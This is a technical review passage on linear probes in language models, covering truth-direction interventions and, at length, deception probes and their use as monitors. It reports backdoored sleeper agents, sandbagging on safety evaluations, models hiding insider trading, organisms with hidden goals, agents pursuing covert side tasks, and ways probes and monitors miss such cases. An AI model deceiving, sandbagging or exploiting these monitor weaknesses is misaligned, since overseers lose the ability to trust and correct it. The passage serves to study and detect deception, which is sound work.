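Probes along (1, 0) and (1, 1) both identify the concept in every row. The (1, 1) probe gives the four activations scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2. The probes differ in their margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest activation, which is 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (1, 1). A support vector machine, the kind of probe that Elazar and colleagues trained, maximises the margin, and logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data without a penalty on large weights. Both methods therefore produce the (1, 1) probe, which puts half of its weight on the task component, even though that component predicts the concept in only two of the four rows.

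Deleting (1, 1) leaves the model unable to answer for the two texts whose activation is now (0, 0). If it guesses on those, its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Someone running a removal test would conclude that the model had used the concept, although it never did. Deleting the difference of means would have avoided this error, because the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). But the difference of means would also mix the two components if the concept and the task answer were correlated in the data.

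Kumar and colleagues checked this on real text with classifiers trained on only one value of the concept, like the networks in the tense experiment. On natural language inference, with negation words as the concept, repeated deletion reduced accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for deletion. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60%. Deleting random directions as a control does not guard against this mistake, because random directions in a large space rarely align with the features the task needs. Giving the correct labels back offers some protection, though a label can also carry information about other features correlated with it.

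So if deleting a property does damage, the model may or may not have used that property. A deletion that does no damage is more informative, and the objection does not undermine Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries at BERT's last layer.

### A board inside a game model

A small model trained on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose, gave more encouraging results. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. The training data did not describe the board, but a probe with a hidden layer could read the state of every square from the model's activations. Linear probes did poorly.

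To test whether the model used this board, the team edited the model's activations until the probe's output matched a different position. They used gradient descent, changing the activations in small steps that moved the probe's output towards the new position. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg traced this failure to the labels "black" and "white" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one, so its colour depends on whether two signals match, which a linear probe cannot detect. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were almost perfectly accurate in the last layer, compared with 34.5% accuracy on a model with random weights.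 *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version.

The linear code made editing much simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction at every layer:

x′ = x + αw

They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 positions and counted wrong and missing moves. Without an edit, the model made an average of 2.72 errors per position. Adding the linear direction reduced this to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 from gradient descent. When they erased discs with the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

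Othello is an unusually favourable case because the position and the player to move completely determine which moves are legal. A single addition produces a specific, checkable set of new moves, which a direction with no role in the model would be very unlikely to do. But even here the model has more than one way to reach its answer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often has the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, simpler rules may be enough, such as whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the unedited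 model computes its moves from the full board.

### Moving statements from false to true

Marks and Tegmark tried a similar edit for truth in language models. To find which activations to change, they compared two prompts, "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada", each followed by "This statement is:". They copied activations one at a time from the run with the true statement into the run with the false one. Copying those at the end of the statement and at its punctuation mark shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE".

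They then added a probe's direction to these activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled each direction so that, as measured by its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect of moving false statements towards truth is

(D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

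If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The table shows effects on statements about Spanish words, a topic absent from every probe's training data.

| Training data | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
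|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
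| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means was usually more effective than logistic regression in interventions, especially in the smaller model, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This fits the reason for preferring it there, which is that logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel unrelated features. But the difference of means moves the activation along everything that differs on average between true and false statements, so on statements like those in its training data it would tend to change the answer whether or not the model has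 a single feature for truth. The transfer from cities or numbers to Spanish words is therefore the informative part of the result.

The last row is a problem for that interpretation. Its direction comes from the control for plausibility and predicts truth poorly, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model it moved false statements 0.70 of the way to true, about as far as the direction from "larger than" did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and plausibility nearly coincide on the Spanish statements, but they leave the question open. Intervening on negated statements, where truth and plausibility diverge, would be a better test.

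In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues raised a model's truthfulness scores by shifting activations along a difference of means while the model wrote its answers. Zou and colleagues did something similar by adding reading vectors. These directions can influence a model's answers and may be useful for controlling it, but the results do not show how the model arrives at an answer without the added vector.

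### Adding is a different test from removing

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the model answers "true" if the score s = u·h is positive, where u is a fixed direction. Adding α times a direction v changes the score by

α(u·v)

while removing v, if it has length 1, changes it by

−(v·h)(u·v)

Adding v with a large enough α can change the answer whenever u·v is nonzero, but removing v has an effect only if the activation normally has a substantial component along v.

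Adding a direction and removing it can also give conflicting results when the model stores redundant information. For example, a model might add two copies of a truth signal to get a score, and answer "true" when the score is positive. It represents a false statement as (−1, −1), for a score of −2. A probe reads only the first copy. Adding 3 to that copy raises the score to 1 and flips the answer to "true", but deleting it gives a score of −1, so the answer stays "false". The first copy contributes half of the original score, but the second is enough to produce the same answer. Running only one of the tests could therefore lead a researcher to conclude either that the probe's direction controls the answer or that it plays no part.

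If adding a direction changes the model's output, the later layers respond to that direction. The evidence is stronger if the shift is no larger than the differences that occur naturally, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it, but the model may have a backup, and Kumar and colleagues' objection applies whenever the probe's direction includes other features.

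### Removing a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the truth direction from *Truth is Universal* changes a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B true and false statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and removed the direction at layer 20 from the activation just before the answer. This flipped 18.1% of the model's "True" and "False" answers, so the direction does affect behaviour in this setting, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise.

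The title refers to a finer question, namely which parts of the direction matter. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions called features, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

A probe w scores this activation as the sum of the terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Researchers can't tell what the probe measures just by picking the features most closely aligned with it, those with the largest w·dᵢ, because an aligned feature that is rarely active adds little to the score. Later layers may also not use an aligned feature even when it is active.

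Tiwari and colleagues therefore also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each. The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give about 2. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
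| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The first row shows that the probe can still help identify features that matter, if one accounts for how active they are. The difference in flipped answers also depends partly on the data. When the team chose features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

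These flips probably have little to do with lying. In one test on 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any removal, so it was hardly giving the opposite of the right answer each time. Removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because there were few "False" answers to change, but the rates also differ, at 12% of "True" answers and 4% of "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model more honest. The features may just make the model more likely to answer "True". The study also covers mainly one model and one layer.

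Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of their main analysis because its weights were unstable. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the penalty on large weights, but with a strong penalty, its 30 most heavily weighted features hardly overlapped with those of a probe trained without one. An explanation based on these weights would depend on a setting that barely affects training accuracy.

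### The scholar of 1500

Removal had much less effect in a case described in a November 2026 forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026). Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models judged 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500 to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. Truth probes also rated these statements as more true when the models played the scholar.

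Removing the truth directions reduced the effect of the role by only 0% to 13%. For a model whose share of "true" answers had risen from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower that share by less than 8 points. If the answers depended on what the probes read, the removal should have brought the models back towards their ordinary answers. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. He concludes that the role acts through some other feature at that position.

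These findings are preliminary. They come from a short post on the forum LessWrong, and Ghosh writes that he is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. He also notes that the results cover only linear probes. The same pattern would appear if the models held a second copy of the truth signal, as in the calculation above, or if later layers rebuilt what the deletion removed, as they did in BERT. To make these explanations less likely, one could repeat the deletion until no new linear probe can read truth at any later layer, and check that the models can still answer ordinary questions.

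Another LessWrong post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a comparison that could help show whether the role makes a model accept the beliefs of 1500 or false statements in general. It pairs false statements that people of the character's era believed with false statements on the same topics that they did not believe. If removing a truth direction reduced agreement with both kinds equally, it would have changed the model's general tendency to say "true" rather than the beliefs that go with the role.

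## Do deception probes detect deception?

Researchers can train deception probes to recognise when a model is being dishonest, rather than whether it treats a statement as true. These probes learn from activations the model produces while it is deceiving someone or has been instructed to. Their performance has ranged from nearly perfect in some tests to worse than chance in others.

### Early successes

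In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. One such model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The team asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, then subtracted its activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes". This gave a direction that predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, without using any information about the trigger. The team cautioned that they did not know whether detection would be as easy in a model that had become deceptive without such training.

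In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on each of two datasets. The first reuses Zou and colleagues' pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, with the same factual statement as the reply to both. The second consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on responses that Llama wrote itself, for example when it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation.

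The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. GPT-4o did about as well by reading only the transcripts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered such probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence against deception.

The 1% applies only to chat that has nothing to do with deception, so the probe could flag a different share of honest responses in the test scenarios. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every setting, and ordinary chat averages 0. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of chat. The table shows what the same threshold does in two other settings.

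| | Average score, honest | Average score, deceptive | AUROC | Honest flagged | Deceptive flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 37% | 99.6% |
| Setting B | −3 | 0 | 0.98 | almost none | 1% |

The probe ranks responses equally well in both settings, but it raises far too many alarms in A and is nearly useless in B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw signs of the problem in A. Their probe fired much less on ordinary chat than on honest responses in the test scenarios, so it may partly detect text related to deception.

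### Lying and deceiving

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false. Deceiving means trying to make someone believe something false, which is possible without lying. Imagine a model that sells a used car and usually knows that the car has been in a crash.

| What the model writes | Does it know this is false? | Does it mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| "It has never been in a crash." | yes | yes |
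| "It passed its inspection last week", which is true | no | yes |
| "It has never been in a crash", after the buyer asks what a dishonest dealer would say | yes | no |
| "It has never been in a crash", when nobody has told the model about the crash | no | no |

A deception detector should flag the first two replies, whereas a lie detector should flag the first but not the second, and may also flag the third if it cannot distinguish a performance from an assertion. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal from it without asserting anything false.

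Researchers often blur the difference between lying and deception. Von Klinski and colleagues note that some developers present their probes as deception probes although the training labels effectively make them lie detectors. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) explicitly targets only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and leaves out statements that are true but misleading. Under this definition, even a true statement counts as a knowing falsehood if the model wrongly believes it is false.

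Probes trained on contrasting instructions learn from labels that record only which instruction the model was given. Such a probe might learn to detect lies, an intention to deceive, or just a mention of dishonesty in the prompt.

### From one kind of lie to another

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tested how well lie detectors carry over in *Liars' Bench* (2025). According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models wrote themselves, in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes four of the datasets:

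- The model has instructions to convince the user of something about itself, such as that it is human.
- Fine-tuning has taught the model the user's gender, and it denies knowing it.
- The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question because the context suggests that the right one would help build a weapon.
- The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it gives the right answer elsewhere.

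On most of the seven datasets, probes trained on contrasting instructions performed close to chance when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary responses. On the denials of knowledge, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Goldowsky-Dill's team had reported AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the same model. A probe at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the threshold, as in setting B above.

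A probe may rank replies well on this dataset for reasons that have little to do with lying. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues could reach an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations. So they also compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On two of the four models, their main directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play did no better on these replies than random directions can.

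To build a direction for knowledge, they then wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places, and took the difference of means. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The result is promising because no text monitor could separate them from the reply alone. But the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, which might also differ in ways unrelated to what the model knows. When the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of a model's lies.

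### Sixteen ways to deceive

Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, hoaxes, partial truths and white lies. They trained a probe on each pair and tested every probe on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B. The table compares a probe trained on the default instructions from Goldowsky-Dill's team with the targeted probe that did best on each dataset. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when it is not under pressure.

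| Dataset | AUROC, default instructions | AUROC, best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The second column of scores is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe after seeing the results. When they used a few held-out examples to choose a single probe in advance, its average score was only 0.721. The differences between probes are partly real, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best of all 16 on the other half in 45% of cases, well above the 6% expected by chance. But it is hard to predict from the kind of deception which probe will work. On artificial test sets for the 16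 kinds, the probe designed for a given kind ranked in the top three only half the time.

The activations do seem to contain the necessary information. On nine of the ten datasets, a linear probe trained on part of the same dataset reached at least 0.993. A researcher who already has labelled examples of the deception she is looking for can therefore build an excellent probe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars try to improve transfer by restricting the probe to selected principal components, which leaves it fewer directions for fitting accidental features of its training set.

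In one test, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe classifies honesty as deceptive when the role requires a lie. This would resemble the failures of truth probes on characters such as the flat-earther.

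They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but also with the probes detecting the wording of the instructions. Distinguishing the two explanations requires cases where a model is instructed to deceive but doesn't.

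### Pirates, robots and correct answers

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) asked four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, factual questions and instructed them to answer either honestly or falsely. Linear probes on the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

Kumar then told the models to answer in a different style, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a child. The probes' average AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, in order from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and dishonest answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which would remove more of these differences.

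Kumar also offers a reply to this seemingly serious objection to deception probes. He added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. They averaged 0.979 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter model. He concludes that the weakness comes from narrow training data and that larger models do not hide deception better.

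For the largest model, however, the new probe also reads a different layer. The table separates the effects of the two changes, using the four styles absent from the new training data.

| Style | Original training data, layer 27 | Original training data, layer 34 | Varied training data, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
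| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came from changing the layer. Training on varied styles added only 0.06 to the average, though it may have contributed more, because Kumar selected the new layer during that training. A researcher who tested only on plain answers would have had no reason to prefer layer 34, since both layers are nearly perfect on those answers.

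Neither change shows that the probe detects lies. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions. The original probe flagged these just as reliably as actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups on the two models Kumar checked. So it detects that the model has been instructed to deceive, whether or not the model does so. Kumar accepts this and thinks the probes trained on varied styles probably do the same. He adds that such a probe could still be useful for monitoring intent. For that to work, a model that forms its own plan to deceive would need to have similar activations to one told to deceive, which these experiments can't test.

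The probes also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on deceptive role-play and 0.147 on examples from MASK.

Kumar also found that a probe restricted to the first principal component of the activations reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components reached at least 0.90. He argues that deception is therefore not a single direction, but this doesn't follow, because a linear probe for two classes always scores along one direction, however many components it combines, and his unrestricted linear probes were almost perfect. The comparison shows only that this direction is not the one along which activations vary most. The failure to transfer is better evidence that different kinds of deception have different directions.

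### Who decides what is a lie?

To score a lie detector, researchers have to know which responses are lies, and that depends on what the model believes. When a model denies knowing how to make a toxin, it may be lying, or it may be repeating a phrase it learned for such questions. According to Anthropic's summary, Lewis Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is fundamentally difficult to tell strategic deception from such reflexive responses. Cases that are easy to label tend to be less interesting. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers at the event, held by an AI safety research organisation, rated transcripts of models that simply follow an instruction to deceive as too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

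Hollinsworth and colleagues, who also work at FAR.AI, accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement. The context may clearly establish the statement, for instance through a tool's output. The model may reliably assert the statement once the researchers remove whatever pushed the model to say the opposite. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the statement.

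In the third kind, researchers build a model organism of deception by fine-tuning a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, then count every denial as a lie. Some of these denials may not be lies, because the model may have learned the behaviour and the denial separately, without representing the goal as its own when asked about it. Suppose the model produces 100 denials and believes only 60 of them to be false. A perfect lie detector would flag those 60, but the researchers would record that it missed 40% of the lies. A detector that fires whenever a question concerns the hidden goal might flag all 100 and appear perfect.

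Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing model organisms often do not hold the beliefs their makers intended, which makes both good and bad results on them hard to interpret. They built 13 new organisms from reasoning models, checked in the chain of thought that each held its hidden belief, and showed that the beliefs carried over to tasks outside the organisms' training. They also assembled prompts that give ordinary models various motives to lie.

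One study compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and a language model that reads the chain of thought and judges whether the model is lying. One of the probes, Did-You-Lie, reads activations after a follow-up question. The study tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and all four did better on more capable models.

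Both probes and the probability classifier did much worse on the trained liars, though Did-You-Lie retained more signal than the others. Only the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing gives 0.5). But the judge had an advantage because the researchers had verified the organisms' beliefs by reading the chain of thought. An organism that lied without writing down what it believed would not have passed their check, and the judge would probably have missed its lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

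The drop matters more than the improvement with capability. When a prompt gives a model a reason to lie, a probe may detect that reason in the context. A model trained to lie has no such text in its context, and neither would a model that had learned to deceive during ordinary training.

### More data and larger probes

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. They assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. For most of the transcripts, they took an existing conversation in which the assistant had answered truthfully or deceptively, then added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is honest after a truthful answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. As with negated statements, neither the word nor the earlier answer is enough by itself to determine whether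 the reply is a lie.

They trained an ensemble of linear probes, an ensemble of probes with a hidden layer, and two larger probes that combine activations from six layers and many tokens. One of the larger probes, the axial probe, is a small transformer.

Their main test uses agents, models that carry out long computer tasks with tools. Each agent gets an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to complete a hidden side task. After every tool call, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The probe should flag every step from the agent's first action on the side task onwards. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 0.980 on the BashArena scenarios. The strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

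These gaps are small but widen at strict thresholds. When both flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed probe might do worse. On big models, linear probes mostly scored close to the larger probes, but with Kimi K3 as the agent, the linear ensemble scored 0.89 and the two larger probes scored 0.98.

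The comparison with text monitors slightly favors the probe. The agent has read the instruction to pursue the side task, so its activations can carry that instruction, while the monitors are given neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. A probe can't do well only by detecting the instruction, because the steps before the first side-task action count as innocent, but it still has this extra information. It would not have this advantage if the agent came up with its own side task.

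The probes kept improving as the training data grew from about 3,000 examples to 152,980. Every sample drew equally on all 28 families, so the gains came from more examples, not more variety. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which adding more data eventually stopped improving probes, but adding new kinds of data kept helping. Probes trained on FIBS may have improved for longer because its data was already so varied.

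FIBS is also largely artificial, as its makers concede, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain any reasoning. FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several domains. It is used to train new probes for deception and sabotage, and to test how the FIBS probes perform on unfamiliar scenarios as models get larger.

### Hidden goals again

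The agent tests don't contradict the sharp drop that Cooney's team found, because those agents had instructions to misbehave. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney's team. They asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about goals it did not have, which it truthfully denied. They removed the chain of thought before applying the probe. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

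| Test | Source of the deception | How researchers established it | Result for probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, prompted lies | Prompts with a motive to lie | Prompted-lying testbed | Better on more capable models |
| Cooney and colleagues, trained liars | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought | Sharp drop |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents | Instruction to pursue a side task | A language model labelled each step | AUROC up to 0.987 |
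| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought | Median AUROC 0.908 |

Better training data and larger probes may explain much of the improvement on trained liars, but the selection of cases probably helped too. Hollinsworth's team kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged and the honest denials that it didn't, which removed doubtful cases. They also trained a separate probe for each organism and reported how well it ranks that organism's own denials. To raise an alarm, an auditor would also need to choose a threshold without knowing which denials are honest.

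The model's own answer was about as informative as the probe. The researchers asked it "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method needs no training data, and its median AUROC was 0.913. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a similar approach was the best of the detectors with access to activations in a 19-team lie-detection contest in July 2026. It used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. Such methods may stop working if a model learns to deny having lied.

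Familiarity could also explain the high scores. Fine-tuning has exposed each organism to its own goal many times, and to the other goals much less or not at all. A probe that detected familiar topics would therefore separate false denials from true ones without detecting falsehood.

The eighth organism provides some evidence against this. It steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users, although the topic and the model's weights were the same. Hollinsworth's team suggest that for free users the organism takes on a persona that does not believe it has the goal. But the system prompts differ, so the probe could also be responding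 to the word "enterprise" in combination with the topic.

They give a similar explanation for the organism that deliberately fails at mathematics, on which the probe's AUROC was 0.63. They think the organism doesn't believe it has this goal when asked, and they use a verbaliser to support this. When they put an example of the organism's bad behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But the denial then contradicts something in the transcript, which makes it the kind of lie they trained the probe on. We therefore can't infer from the higher score what the organism believed before it saw the example. If high scores count as evidence that the organisms believe they have a hidden goal, and low scores as evidence that they don't, these tests can't show that the probe is wrong.

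## Does it matter what a probe reads if it only has to raise an alarm?

A company can train a probe to flag its model's responses for review without settling what the model believes. Somebody can then check the flagged responses and count how often the probe was right. For this use, the probe only has to be right often enough, and cheap enough to run, on the data it is applied to. It has to read the property it is named after if it is offered as an explanation, because an explanation is a claim about the model.

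The objections raised against probes from 2019 to 2021 seem not to apply when a probe only has to raise an alarm. Memorising which words tend to occur in attacks helps a probe for as long as attackers keep using those words. It doesn't matter whether the probe or the network separated the classes, so Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the most accurate probe is sound. The model doesn't have to use what the probe reads either, since a by-product of deception would reveal it just as well as a cause. Even a confound does no harm as long as it stays correlated with the property the probe is meant to detect.

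An operator can measure a probe's accuracy only on past cases. If the probe relies on a confound, that confound may later stop correlating with the property the probe is meant to detect. The probe then misses cases it used to catch, and the operator may not notice, because nearly all the alarms were false even before the change.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive and that a probe flags 1% of honest responses. If π is the share of deceptive responses, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

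rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe with a 1% false-positive rate and 95% recall, at the low end of what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, catches 95 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Better recall hardly helps, because even if the probe caught all 100, it would raise 10,099 alarms in total. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest responses.

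The usual remedy is to have a slower and more accurate monitor check whatever the probe flags. If that monitor confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false alarms remain, and the second monitor has processed only 1% of the traffic. This assumes the two monitors' errors are independent. If the same cue triggers false alarms in both, the second removes fewer of them.

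Now suppose the deceptive responses change, so that the probe catches 5 of them instead of 95. The total number of alarms falls from 10,094 to 10,004, a drop of less than 1%, so someone watching only the total would not notice that the probe had almost stopped catching deceptive responses.

### Probes as a first filter

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built a monitor for conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write the training examples. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so the team varied them and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "trivial". Their preferred probe reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, scores each token, and averages the scores using weights that it also computes from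 the activations.

On six datasets from other sources, the probe ranked conversations about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It needed about a millionth of the computation, because Llama computes the activations anyway. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probe nor most of the other monitors should be used alone where a false alarm affects users.

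They instead send the cases where the probe is least certain to a language model and average the two scores. This worked better than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. They treat the cases closest to the median score as the least certain. That makes sense on their test sets, where half of the conversations are high-stakes. In traffic with one bad case in 10,000, the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one, so an operator would need another rule for choosing which cases to send.

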